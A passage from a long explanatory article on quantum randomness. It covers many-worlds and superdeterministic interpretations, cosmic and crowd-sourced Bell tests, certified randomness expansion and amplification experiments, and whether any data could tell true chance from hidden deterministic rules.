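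The result is a deterministic world in which no program can predict the outcomes of an endless series of measurements better than the Born rule does. This guarantee doesn't cover a short series, because a random sequence can start with any digits.

### Many worlds

In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the quantum state always follows the Schrödinger equation, so it never collapses, and that there are no hidden positions. When a detector measures an electron's spin, it shows "up" in one branch of the world and "down" in another, with a copy of the physicist in each. The account is deterministic, because the state of the universe at one time fixes all its later branches. It also needs no faster-than-light influences, because Bell derived his inequality by assuming that each measurement has a single result, which Everett's account rejects.

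A predictor who knew the whole state of the universe would know that both results will occur. If the physicist asked, "Which one will I see?", the predictor could not give a single answer, because the physicist will have a successor in each branch. After the measurement but before looking at the detector, each successor can ask which branch they are in. That question has an answer, but the state of the universe doesn't contain it, because that state describes both successors equally well.

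The main difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation is explaining what probability means if every possible result occurs. If a measurement has amplitudes of 0.6 for "up" and 0.8 for "down", the Born rule gives probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, yet there seems to be one branch for each result. Giving each branch equal weight would predict the wrong frequencies. After 1,000 such measurements, nearly all the possible sequences of results contain about 500 "ups", but about 360 occur in experiments.

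Several Everettians answer with a symmetry argument. If two branches have amplitudes of equal size, nothing relevant distinguishes them, so a person should consider them equally likely. If the amplitudes are unequal, letting something else in the surroundings vary can split the branches into smaller ones with equal amplitudes. The "up" branch can split into 9 branches and the "down" branch into 16, each with an amplitude of 0.2, because 9 × 0.2² is 0.36 and 16 × 0.2² is 0.64. Of the 25 equal branches, 9 show "up", so its probability is 9/25, or 0.36, which matches the Born rule.

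On this reading, probability is a person's credence about which branch they are in. David Deutsch and David Wallace reached the same probabilities by asking how a rational person who expects to branch should bet. Critics object that these arguments assume that splitting the surroundings doesn't change the probability of "up", when they should prove it. Everettians reply that decoherence is gradual and produces no exact number of branches, so counting branches is not a real alternative way to assign probabilities. They add that theories with real chance have a similar gap, because those theories also assume without proof that chances should guide belief.

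People in some branches would still observe misleading results. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, describe how a million quantum coin tosses produce one world where every coin lands heads. Physicists there would arrive at a false theory. An Everettian can say only that such branches have very little weight.

### Superdeterminism

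Superdeterminists deny measurement independence and so keep both determinism and locality. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft, for example, suggested that the world works like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update by a fixed rule. Everything then shares a past, including the particles and the devices that choose the settings. The correlation between settings and hidden variables doesn't have to be very strong, as the earlier calculation for a drifting source showed.

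Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019) argue in *Rethinking Superdeterminism* that quantum theory may be the statistics of a deeper, deterministic theory, which would explain why measurements have single results. They base this on chaotic systems, in which individual motions follow non-linear equations but the probabilities spread over many possible states always follow a linear one. That linear equation looks very similar to the Schrödinger equation for probabilities.

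A deterministic theory would not automatically allow prediction. Hossenfelder and Palmer illustrate this with newborn babies. A baby's blood type is a property of the baby. If the world is deterministic, whether the baby will ever climb Mount Everest is also settled, but the information is scattered over an enormous region. Likewise, the information that determines a quantum result may lie partly outside the particle.

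Sabine Hossenfelder proposed in 2011 that a small, cold detector might make the hidden variables change slowly enough to notice. Repeated measurements on identically prepared particles would then give similar results more often than quantum theory predicts, so one result would help predict the next. Waegell and McQueen do not find the proposed tests compelling.

The most serious objection to superdeterminism is that it undermines all experiments. If every mouse exposed to smoke gets cancer, scientists conclude that smoke causes cancer because they assume that the mice were a fair sample. A tobacco company could answer that some hidden factor had steered only cancer-prone mice into the smoke. Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser wrote in 1976 that anyone who takes such possibilities seriously has "abandoned in advance the whole enterprise" of finding laws by experiment. A theory that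 undermined all experiments would also undermine the evidence for itself.

Superdeterminists reply that the correlation affects only certain quantum experiments. Waegell and McQueen agree that this is logically possible. The same coin tosses could assign patients fairly in a drug trial and still be correlated with the photons in a Bell test. But superdeterminists have to explain why the correlation is limited to those experiments. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) describes their answer, that a deeper law would justify this limit, but nobody has worked out such a law convincingly.

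In one worked example, every point of space contains a complete copy of the universe. If all the copies start out the same, each particle carries information about every future measurement setting, and Bell tests give the results that quantum theory predicts. Gerardo Ciepielewski, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky published this model in 2023 to show that the necessary starting conditions can be simple. They don't regard it as a serious rival to other accounts.

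Tim Palmer suggests that the possible states of the universe form a fractal, and that some combinations of settings and hidden variables cannot occur because they fall outside it. In the version in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023), Alice and Bob choose their settings freely and the hidden state depends on both choices. Waegell and McQueen argue that this makes the theory nonlocal and no longer superdeterministic.

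They call superdeterminism "pre-scientific". It has only toy models and no confirmed predictions of its own, but nobody has shown that it must undermine the rest of science. In their view, it does mean that experimenters are systematically misled when they think they could have measured the same photons differently, though they have every reason to think so.

### Letting quasars and crowds choose

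Experimenters can make a failure of measurement independence less plausible by basing the measurement settings on very distant events. In 2018 Dominik Rauch, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues ran a Bell test on La Palma in the Canary Islands with two large telescopes pointed at quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. Whether each arriving quasar photon was redder or bluer determined the setting for measuring an entangled photon.

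The result exceeded the limit for local hidden variables by 9.3 standard deviations. Light from the nearer quasar had left about 7.8 billion years ago, so a common cause could have produced the correlation only by acting before then or by altering the light on its way. The experiment left the detection loophole open. Another test in the same year, by Jian-Wei Pan's group in China, closed that loophole and used starlight to choose the measurement settings, but the stars were close enough that a common cause could have acted as recently as 11 years before the experiment.

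People can also choose the settings. In the BIG Bell Test, on 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers played an online game in which they typed series of 0s and 1s that were meant to be unpredictable. Their 97 million digits went to 12 laboratories on five continents, which ran experiments with photons, atoms and superconducting circuits. The results agreed with quantum theory. People are poor at inventing random digits, but predictable settings undermine the test only if the particles' behaviour can depend on the prediction.

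Jason Gallicchio, Andrew Friedman and David Kaiser proposed in 2014 that light from patches of the cosmic microwave background could also determine the detector settings. This light was emitted about 13.8 billion years ago, before the light from any quasar. It is hard to use because telescopes and the atmosphere also emit microwaves, so local noise might determine the settings instead.

These tests very effectively rule out correlations that arose recently and nearby. They are much weaker evidence against a theory in which everything has been correlated since the Big Bang, because those correlations would include quasars and human brains. Many cosmologists think that the whole visible universe was in contact before a very short period of extremely fast expansion, in which case no source in the sky would be completely independent of any other.

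### Colbeck and Renner's theorem

In 2011, Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner concluded that no extra information could allow better predictions than the quantum state does. Their theorem assumes that quantum theory gives the right statistics, and that experimenters can choose each measurement setting independently of everything that a signal at the speed of light from the choice could not reach.

The central step uses entangled photons that always agree when they meet polarisers at the same angle. Suppose some extra information gives Alice's photon a probability p of passing at 0 degrees. Bob measures the other photon at a slightly different angle, so the two results disagree with a probability of only sin² of the difference between the angles. The probability that Bob's photon passes can therefore differ from p by no more than the probability of disagreement.

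The same reasoning links Bob's angle to a slightly larger one for Alice, and so on up to 90 degrees. With 100 steps of 0.9 degrees, the total change is at most

100 × sin²(0.9°) ≈ 0.025

on average. But a photon that passes at 90 degrees is one that would fail at 0 degrees, so the chain ends at 1 − p. The average difference between p and 1 − p is thus at most 0.025, and p lies within about 0.012 of one half on average. More steps bring it as close to one half as anyone likes, so the extra information is useless.

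The chain works only if Alice's probability, given the extra information, does not depend on Bob's setting. Otherwise, someone with the information could learn Bob's choices instantly from far away. In Bohmian mechanics, where the extra information is the particle positions, these probabilities are 0 or 1 and do depend on distant settings. The theorem is consistent with Bohmian mechanics only because nobody can know the positions. It also supports Valentini's point that anyone who could predict outcomes for such pairs better than the Born rule allows could send signals faster than light. The theorem does not apply to superdeterminism, which rejects the free choice of settings.

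Colbeck and Renner covered unequal probabilities with a method similar to the Everettian splitting into 25 branches. They added a further result so that all combinations became equally likely, then applied the argument for equal probabilities. In 2013, GianCarlo Ghirardi and Raffaele Romano objected that the free-choice assumption was too strong, and constructed models that predict outcomes better than quantum theory does in some cases with unequal probabilities.

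Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, argues that the mistake is elsewhere. Adding the further result transforms the experiment, and the proof assumes what it has to prove, that this transformation affects a rival theory's predictions in the same way as it affects quantum theory's. Klaas Landsman found in 2015 that a rigorous version of the proof needs extra technical assumptions with unclear physical justification, which supports this criticism.

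According to Lin's analysis, the theorem holds when the odds are even and, trivially, when the result is certain. For probabilities in between, a theory could give more information about the result than quantum theory does, within limits. For example, one of two entangled particles might have a probability of 0.36 for "up" and 0.64 for "down". In the best of the models that Lin studied, the extra information would guarantee "down" in 28 per cent of cases and leave even odds in the rest. Someone who always guessed "down" would still be right 64 per cent of the time, but would know which 28 per cent of the guesses were certain to be right.

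If the argument extends to nuclei, nobody could ever improve on even odds when predicting whether a nucleus will decay within one half-life. The probability that it will decay in the next minute is usually far from one half, and in such cases the theorem, without the disputed step, does not rule out a better forecast. No known theory provides a better forecast that anybody could use.

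## Can an experiment certify that its results were unpredictable?

Some experiments with entangled particles can certify that nobody could have predicted their results, if certain assumptions hold. The results alone could never show this, because digits copied from a published book of random numbers pass the same statistical tests as the originals. In *Experimental randomness amplification*, Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2026) conclude that unpredictability is a property of the process that produces a string of digits, not of the string.

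Encryption can be broken when the process that generates its random numbers is poor. An RSA public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to its owner, contains the product of two large secret primes. In 2012, two groups of researchers collected millions of these keys and found that some shared a prime because the devices that generated them had too little randomness. A simple calculation finds the shared prime and breaks both keys.

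### Why a quantum device is not enough

Measuring an electron with a vertical spin along a horizontal axis should give even odds, but real instruments are noisy, and the noise may hide information about the result. Suppose an instrument gives a random answer, unrelated to the spin, 2 per cent of the time. In *Maximal intrinsic randomness of noisy quantum measurements*, Curran, Moradi and colleagues (2025) calculated how much an eavesdropper could exploit such noise. In the worst case, the instrument secretly switches between two axes, tilted 11.5 degrees above and below the horizontal. The average over both axes matches the noisy instrument exactly, but an eavesdropper who knows which axis is used each time can correctly guess 60 per cent of the results.

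Noise in the electron's starting direction makes this worse. If the preparation and the measurement both have about 29 per cent noise, the eavesdropper could know every result, even though the two possible results still occur equally often.

Curran (2026), in *Quantum randomness beyond projective measurements*, describes methods ranging from those that depend on a detailed model of the device to those that need no such model. The latter, called device-independent methods, rely only on the statistics of the results and assume nothing about how the devices work inside.

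### How a Bell violation limits an eavesdropper

Roger Colbeck proposed in 2007 that a Bell test could certify that its results were unpredictable. Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, could predict every result for every setting, and her predictions for Alice did not depend on Bob's setting, or those for Bob on Alice's. Her predictions would then be a list of fixed answers, and fixed answers give a CHSH value S of at most 2. If Alice and Bob measure S above 2, Eve must sometimes be wrong, even if she built the equipment.

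Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, worked out how often. If the settings are perfectly random, the probability that Eve guesses one result correctly is at most

P = 1/2 + 1/2 √(2 − S²/4)

The formula comes from a trade-off between the size of S and Eve's ability to guess. Take a pair of photons whose state has amplitude cos θ for "both pass" and sin θ for "neither passes", with θ between 0 and 45 degrees. Eve's best guess about one photon is "pass", which is right with probability cos² θ. The largest S this state can give is 2√(1 + sin² 2θ). As θ falls from 45 degrees to 0, where the photons are not entangled, Eve's chance of being right rises from 1/2 to 1 and the largest S falls from 2√2 to 2. Eliminating θ from the two expressions gives the formula, and Eve gains nothing by mixing different states.

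| S | Eve's best guess, by quantum theory | Random bits per result | Eve's best guess, if quantum theory may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.271 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 2.414 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2.83 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.79 |

A result contains −log₂ P random bits, a quantity called its min-entropy. Processing the result can yield roughly that many nearly perfect bits.

The last column assumes only that the devices cannot be used to send messages faster than light, even by someone who knows all their hidden variables. Eve's best strategy is then to mix pairs with fixed answers, for which S is 2, with the hypothetical devices of Popescu and Rohrlich, for which S is 4 and each result is equally likely to go either way. To reach a given S, a fraction (S − 2)/2 of the pairs must be hypothetical devices, so she guesses right with probability 3/2 − S/4. At the largest S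 that quantum theory allows, she would still guess right 79 per cent of the time.

### Forty-two certified bits

Pironio and colleagues tested the method with two ytterbium atoms in vacuum chambers about a metre apart. They entangled the atoms 3,016 times in about a month. The two results agreed in about 78, 81 and 81 per cent of trials for three combinations of settings and in about 20 per cent for the fourth, which gives S = 2.414.

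The formula gives 0.20 bits per trial for this S, or about 610 bits for the whole run, but Pironio and colleagues certified only 42. With so few trials, luck could have raised S, and the devices might have changed their behaviour from one trial to the next. To be 99 per cent sure, the team subtracted about 0.38 from S. The remaining 2.04 gives about 0.014 bits per trial, or 41 in all, and a slightly tighter version of the bound gives 42.

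The run used far more random bits than it produced, because each trial needed two to choose the settings. A longer run can produce more than it uses if nearly every trial has the same combination of settings and the others are used only occasionally. The number of random bits needed then grows roughly as the square root of the number of trials, while the output grows in proportion to the number of trials. Physicists call this randomness expansion, and two experiments with photons achieved it in 2021.

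### Is the argument circular?

Expansion needs some perfectly random bits to start. If Alice and Bob chose their settings by a fixed rule, Eve could work out the settings beforehand and load the devices with answers that give any S she liked. The certificate therefore looks circular, because proving randomness this way requires assuming it.

Expansion resolves only part of this objection. It produces more random bits than it uses, but it leaves the source of the first ones unexplained. Randomness amplification goes further because it starts with bits that are only partly unpredictable.

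Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani defined a weak source of randomness in the 1980s. Someone who knows all the earlier bits, and anything else available beforehand, can guess the next bit correctly with probability at most 1/2 + μ. The bias μ is 0 for perfectly random bits and 1/2 for completely predictable ones.

If the bias were the same for every bit, a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann would remove it. He took the bits in pairs, kept only the pairs 01 and 10, and wrote 0 for each 01 and 1 for each 10. With a constant bias, these pairs are equally likely. But the bias of a weak source can vary. If μ is 0.1, the first bit of every pair could be fair while the second is 1 with probability 0.6. The pair 01 then has a probability of 0.3 and the pair 10 only 0.2, so 60 per cent of the output bits are 0.

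Santha and Vazirani proved that every classical procedure, meaning a fixed rule that turns the source's string into another string, fails in a similar way. For any such rule, there is a weak source biased towards the strings that the rule turns into 0, or towards those that it turns into 1. A second, independent source would solve the problem, but *Robust amplification of Santha-Vazirani sources with three devices* (2013) points out that if all the sources in the laboratory might be correlated, they amount to a single weak source.

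A Bell test can supply a second string that the weak source did not produce. Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *Free randomness can be amplified*, used weak bits to choose among many measurement angles, arranged in a chain of small steps like the one in their theorem about extra information. Doubling the number of angles halves Eve's remaining advantage, but it also requires one more weak bit at each station, which can raise her advantage by a factor of ((1 + 2μ)/(1 − 2μ))². Doubling helps only if this factor is below 2, which requires a bias μ below 0.086. If Alice and Bob must also use weak bits to check that the correlations are as strong as quantum theory predicts, the limit falls to 0.058.

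Rodrigo Gallego and colleagues then proved that a Bell test with five stations can amplify the randomness of any source that is not completely predictable, as *Robust Device Independent Randomness Amplification* (2013) recounts. These early methods were impractical because they needed too many devices, tolerated no noise or produced very few bits.

### The Zurich experiment

Andreas Wallraff's group at ETH Zurich amplified randomness with an improved version of the superconducting circuits from its Bell tests. To allow for imperfect settings, the team replaced the CHSH inequality with another one. If the two possible results are labeled 0 and 1, P(ab, xy) is the share of all trials in which Alice and Bob use settings x and y and get results a and b.

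Suppose a pair has fixed answers, and both are 0 when both settings are 0. For setting 1, either Bob's answer is 1, or Alice's is 1, or both are 0. Each case shows up at a different combination of settings, as the results 01 at settings 01, 10 at settings 10, or 00 at settings 11. If all four combinations of settings were equally likely, P(00, 00) could therefore not exceed the sum of the other three shares. With weak sources, the probability of each combination lies between (1/2 − μ)² and (1/2 + μ)². Fixed answers then require that

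S_μ = (1/2 − μ)² P(00, 00) − (1/2 + μ)² [P(01, 01) + P(10, 10) + P(00, 11)] ≤ 0

A positive S_μ shows that Eve cannot know all the results, even though she can partly predict the settings.

The circuits were 30 metres apart, and the group ran 1,342,177,280 trials in about nine hours. Each trial ended about 3 nanoseconds before light could have carried one station's setting to the other's detector. S averaged 2.271, and S_μ was 0.00296 for a bias of 0.75 per cent.

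The settings came from commercial quantum random number generators. Nobody can measure their bias, because it depends on what the best-informed eavesdropper could guess. A statistical test can show that a claimed bias is too low, but not that it is correct. The generators passed such tests for a claimed bias of 0.75 per cent. The manufacturer says their bias is below 0.001 per cent.

### Why the yield was so low

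The results of the Bell test were only partly unpredictable, so the group combined them with another string of weak bits in a randomness extractor. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. The extractor counts the places where both strings have a 1, and writes 0 if the count is even or 1 if it is odd. It then shifts one string by a place and counts again to get the next bit. For example, 1011 and 1101 share a 1 in two places, so the first bit is 0. Shifting the second string to the right gives 0110, which shares a 1 with the first string in only one place, so the next bit is 1. If the strings are independent and Eve knows little enough about each, she cannot tell whether a count is odd or even.

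The first version produced 20,431,465 bits, or about 0.015 per trial, far below the 0.12 in the table. Most of the loss happened in the extractor. Each string had two bits per trial, and this extractor can use only the amount by which the combined unpredictability of the two strings exceeds the length of one. The group's formula implies that the results supplied about 0.134 bits of unpredictability per trial, slightly more than 0.12, partly because it counts the results of both stations. The weak bits supplied 1.957 rather than 2 because of their possible bias. The total of 2.091 exceeds 2 by 0.091. The proof allows only a sixth of this excess to be extracted, mainly to protect against an eavesdropper who can store quantum states, which leaves 0.015.

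For the version published in *Nature* in May 2026, Kulikov and colleagues used a different extractor, which remains secure even if Eve has quantum information about the weak sources. It produced 45,025,658 bits from the same number of trials, with a failure probability of at most 10⁻¹². The whole procedure used 5,368,709,120 weak bits, so the output is less than 1 per cent as long as the input. The procedure is meant to improve the quality of the bits, not to increase their number.

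### A public randomness service

In June 2025 NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder opened a public service called CURBy, which publishes random numbers from a Bell test with entangled photons. Each successful run consists of about 15 million trials and yields 512 bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded.

CURBy assumes that the settings of its Bell test are close to perfectly random, so it does not amplify randomness as the Zurich experiment does. Its main advance is that outsiders can audit it. The organisations involved keep separate records, and every entry includes a hash of earlier entries, some of them from the other organisations' records. Nobody can later change the data or swap the extractor's input without leaving visible mismatches. CURBy's numbers suit lotteries and random audits, in which everyone should learn the result at the same time, but they cannot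 serve as secret keys because anyone can read them.

### Certificates from a distant quantum computer

A Bell test requires two separate devices, and the user must be sure they cannot communicate. Someone who rents a quantum computer over the internet cannot check this. In 2025 researchers at the bank JPMorganChase and the quantum computing company Quantinuum used a different test, which relies on the difficulty of a calculation.

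The user sends the computer a random sequence of operations on its qubits, which are two-level quantum systems. The computer carries them out, measures the qubits and returns a string of bits. According to quantum theory, some strings are more probable than others, and the operations determine which. An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of a returned string, but only slowly. The user scores the returned strings by averaging their probabilities, multiplying by the number of possible strings and subtracting 1. A perfect quantum computer scores about 1, and strings unrelated to the operations score about 0. If the strings come back quickly and score well, a quantum computer must have produced them. Under plausible assumptions, even a quantum computer cannot score well with predictable strings.

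The first experiment, on 56 qubits, certified 71,313 bits but needed perfectly random input. Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, removed this requirement and used 64 qubits of a newer machine. They sent the operations one layer at a time and held back the choice of measurement until the quantum state was ready. Answers then took 30 milliseconds on average, which left a cheat very little time to run a simulation. Of 23,651 answers, 53 missed the 40-millisecond deadline. A supercomputer checked 11,961 of the answers, and the score was 0.586.

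The deadline also limits where an impostor could be. Light travels about 9,000 kilometres in 30 milliseconds, so an impostor more than 4,500 kilometres away could not have answered in time. An impostor 3,000 kilometres away would have had only 10 milliseconds to calculate.

Liu and colleagues can amplify a user's own weak source even if it has less than half a bit of unpredictability per bit, whereas the Zurich experiment needed about 0.98 bits. In exchange, their certificate assumes that nobody had a fast way to simulate the quantum computer or analyse the weak source during the experiment. If someone discovers such a method later, the numbers already generated stay secure.

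### What each certificate assumes

| Certificate | Assumptions about the random input | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pironio and colleagues | The settings are perfectly random | Quantum theory is correct, and the atoms do not influence each other during a measurement |
| CURBy | The settings are close to perfectly random | The stations cannot signal faster than light, and the recording equipment works correctly |
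| Kulikov and colleagues | The bias is at most 0.75 per cent, and the devices' earlier results do not influence the sources | Quantum theory is correct and complete, the stations cannot signal faster than light, and the recording equipment and computers work correctly |
| Liu and colleagues | The weak source is partly unpredictable and stays hidden from Eve | No computer can simulate the quantum computer before the deadline |

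If the numbers have to stay secret, the Zurich group must also assume that its devices do not leak the results.

None of these certificates can rule out a completely predetermined world, in which the settings are as fixed as the results. In the Zurich inequality, a completely predictable source has μ = 1/2, so the factor (1/2 − μ)² is 0 and S_μ cannot be positive whatever the data. Colbeck and Renner see no way to close this gap completely. Amplification makes the sceptic's position more extreme. A moderate correlation between the settings and the hidden variables is enough to explain an ordinary Bell test, but by Gallego's proof, if anything in the world supplies bits that are even slightly unpredictable in Santha and Vazirani's sense, quantum devices can in principle turn them into nearly perfect ones.

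Bohmian mechanics is also compatible with certified randomness. The security proof assumes that quantum theory is complete, meaning that Eve has no information beyond the quantum state. Bohmians reject this as a description of the world but accept it as a limit on what anyone in quantum equilibrium can know. On their account, the certified bits were determined, but nobody inside the world could have predicted them.

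## Could data ever tell true chance from a hidden deterministic rule?

No record of results can rule out every possible deterministic rule, though it can rule out particular ones. For any chance process, there is a deterministic model that gives the same probabilities, and some simple deterministic systems produce results that behave exactly like coin tosses. To choose between chance and a hidden rule, physicists need other evidence, such as whether the rule belongs to a successful theory and whether it would allow signals faster than light.

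### A deterministic rule that produces coin tosses

Take a number x between 0 and 1 and double it, then subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more. Mathematicians write this rule as x → 2x mod 1 and call it the doubling map. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Suppose an observer sees only which half x is in, and writes 0 if x is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Starting from 0.3, the record is

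0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …

These are the digits of 0.3 in binary, 0.0100110011… Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal notation, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that has crossed the point. The observer therefore sees the next digit of the starting number at each step.

If the doubling map's starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its record of binary digits has the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. The numbers that begin with a given string of n binary digits fill an interval of length 1/2ⁿ, so each string has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. No statistical test of the record can therefore tell the map from a coin.

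All the disorder in the record comes from the starting number. Someone who knows that number to within a thousandth can predict about ten results, and to within a millionth, about twenty. A computer that keeps only 53 binary digits of x reaches 0 after 53 steps and stays there.

The doubling map does not determine the past, because 0.3 and 0.8 both lead to 0.6. The related baker's map keeps the digits that the doubling map discards. Its state is a point (x, y) in a square. The coordinate x doubles as before, and the digit it loses becomes the first digit of y. This makes the square twice as wide and half as high, cuts it in two and puts the right half on top of the left, much as a baker folds dough. A particle bouncing between suitably placed mirrors would follow this rule.

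### A deterministic model for every chance process

The philosopher Charlotte Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, asked how often such matches occur. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything observed. In a deterministic model, these probabilities come from the spread of starting states, and the observer must be unable to tell some states apart, like the observer who sees only which half x is in.

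For every chance process, there is a deterministic system that observations cannot distinguish from it. The system's state can be a complete list of past and future results, with a pointer at the present one. At each step, the rule moves the pointer forward one place, and the observer sees only the result there. If the lists have the same probabilities as the histories of the chance process, the two models give the same probabilities for everything observable. Similarly, radioactive decay could look random even if each nucleus had a lifetime fixed in advance.

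Werndl calls this construction a "cheat" because it writes the outcomes into the states. It doesn't explain the outcomes or help anyone predict them, but it shows that a record of outcomes can never refute determinism in general.

Many non-chaotic deterministic systems also look partly random to an observer with limited accuracy. Suppose a point moves around a circle by √2 − 1 (about 0.414) of a full turn at each step, and an observer sees only whether it is in the left or the right half. If every starting position is equally likely, a point in one half moves to the other about 83 per cent of the time. But small errors never grow, so a long record narrows down the position until the observer can predict nearly every step, whereas the past record does not help with the doubling map.

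From the 1960s onwards, mathematicians discovered that some of the deterministic systems scientists use can produce independent results, like tosses of a coin or rolls of a die. Examples include a billiard table with rounded obstacles, some systems of colliding hard balls, and Lorenz's simplified equations for the weather. In some systems, a natural observation gives independent results, such as noting which half of a square a particle is in. In others, the observation needed is too complicated to correspond to any realistic measurement. Nobody knows whether every chance process has a deterministic equivalent that avoids the cheat.

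### Would sharper instruments help?

Suppose an instrument shows the first ten binary digits of x, which locates it to within about a thousandth. Nine of the ten digits in the next reading are then predictable, because they are old digits that have moved one place to the left. The last digit is new and is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The new last digit in each ten-digit reading can be described in two ways. In the deterministic description, it was already part of x and has just come into view. In the random description, a coin toss creates it at that step. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every series of ten-digit readings. An instrument that reads twenty digits would rule out a coin that creates the tenth digit, but not one that creates the twentieth.

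The version with coin tosses is a Markov process, in which the probability of the next result depends only on the present one. Werndl proved that for a large class of chaotic systems, and for any ε > 0, there is a Markov process whose outcome stays within ε of the system's true state, except with a probability of less than ε. Independent tosses alone cannot achieve this, because at high accuracy the present reading limits what can come next.

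In *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, Werndl (2011) extended the results to systems that move continuously. The equivalent chance processes stay in one state for a certain time and then jump to another at random. Scientists already use such processes, for example to model queues. So no general statistical difference would show whether a system is deterministic.

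### Suppes, Winnie and Werndl

In 1993 the American philosopher Patrick Suppes used theorems by the mathematician Donald Ornstein to argue that neither determinism nor its denial can be refuted. Suppes and Acacio de Barros later wrote that with chaotic phenomena "we are in a position to choose either a deterministic or stochastic model". (A stochastic model is one with chance in it.)

Ornstein's theorems support only part of this conclusion. For each level of accuracy, some chance process fits the observations, but no single one fits at every level. A model in which a coin toss creates the tenth digit at each step fails once an instrument can read twenty digits, because the instrument shows the result of each supposed toss ten steps earlier.

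In 1998 the philosopher John Winnie argued against Suppes that there is good inductive reason to believe the deterministic model. His reason was that each time measurements become more accurate, a believer in chance has to adopt a new process on a smaller scale, while the deterministic model never has to change.

In *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, Werndl accepts this argument only if measurements could become more accurate without limit. Finer measurements would then eventually rule out every chance process with a smallest scale. But real instruments have limits. Suppose a coin toss really does create the hundredth digit of x. Observers with ten, twenty and thirty digits would see the pattern Winnie describes, since each better instrument would show that the earlier "tosses" were already settled. They would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

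Werndl relies on indirect evidence to choose between deterministic and chance models. Results from animal breeding support Darwin's theory of natural selection, even though breeders select animals artificially, because one well-confirmed theory covers both kinds of selection. In the same way, the successes of Newton's mechanics elsewhere support the deterministic model of a billiard table, while the rival chance process belongs to no established theory. Indirect evidence can also favour chance. Statistical physics supports a probabilistic model of a gas's temperature and pressure, but not a deterministic model made of lists of outcomes.

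The philosopher Samir Okasha objected to an earlier version of this idea. Any two statements A and B follow from the combined statement "A and B", so if a common source were enough, every statement would support every other. Werndl avoids this problem by requiring the common source to be a well-confirmed theory.

Indirect evidence is a good reason to prefer Newton's model for ordinary predictions, but it can't settle whether a real billiard ball is deterministic in every detail. On a table one metre long, the hundredth binary digit of a ball's position corresponds to about 10⁻³⁰ metres, far less than the width of a proton. Newton's mechanics has no successful predictions at that scale.

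Quantum theory, the well-confirmed theory of radioactive nuclei, gives a reason to reject a bare list of preset lifetimes, which belongs to no theory. But it does not help to choose between textbook collapse and Bohmian mechanics, because both give the same tested predictions and so have the same support. Winnie's argument does not help either, since more accurate measurements have never revealed an earlier sign of when a nucleus will decay. If Bohmian mechanics is true, his argument also fails because quantum equilibrium limits the accuracy of every measurement.

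### Kinds of randomness that no program can distinguish

Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, argue that the problem is worse because there are different kinds of randomness. A Martin-Löf random sequence passes every computable test. Schnorr's weaker definition uses only tests for which a program can calculate the exact probability of the set of sequences flagged at each stage. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is therefore Schnorr random, but some Schnorr random sequences fail one of Martin-Löf's tests. A fair coin has zero probability of producing one of these sequences.

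Barrett and Huttegger imagine a law of nature under which an endless series of quantum coin tosses always gives an exceptional sequence. The results would not be independent, yet no program could discover this, however much of the record it read. Suppose a program correctly identifies some sequence as Martin-Löf random. It must give its answer after reading finitely many digits, say a million. Consider a second sequence that starts with the same million digits and continues with an exceptional sequence. It is also exceptional, because a finite stretch at the start does not affect whether an endless sequence is exceptional. The program reads the same million digits, gives the same answer and is wrong.

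Ordinary tests can provide evidence against hidden deterministic rules with simpler patterns. Some researchers go too far in concluding that people limited to ordinary computation can have no evidence at all that quantum results are truly random, because their argument concerns a rule designed so that no program can detect its pattern.

The imagined law is also incomplete. If it gave every finite string of results the same probability as a fair coin does, it would be the law of a fair coin, and the sequences would be Martin-Löf random with probability 1. It must therefore either give some finite strings a different probability or leave their probabilities undefined. Barrett and Huttegger do not specify which, so it is unclear what the law predicts for the finite records that physicists collect.

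Eagle defines randomness in terms of what a community can predict, and on that definition physicists already have good evidence that quantum results are random. Barrett and Huttegger reject this answer because they want to know whether quantum theory describes the world correctly, and that does not depend on physicists' abilities.

### Does the universe run on a short program?

Some computer scientists have proposed that the hidden rule is a short program. Konrad Zuse suggested in the 1960s that the universe is a kind of cellular automaton. Jürgen Schmidhuber argued around 2000 that universes with short descriptions are more probable than others, and suggested that radioactive decays are pseudorandom. Stephen Wolfram has argued that a simple program may underlie physics.

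Wolfram's best-known example of disorder from a simple program is called Rule 30. It acts on a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the middle cell takes the values

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, …

The sequence looks disorderly even though the rule fits in one sentence.

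If radioactive decays came from a short pseudorandom program, their record would have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, and someone who found the program and its current state could predict them. Such a discovery would be as convincing as the clock readings that explained the seeds of the US elliptic curves. But failing to find a program is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because a good generator would pass every practical test for randomness.

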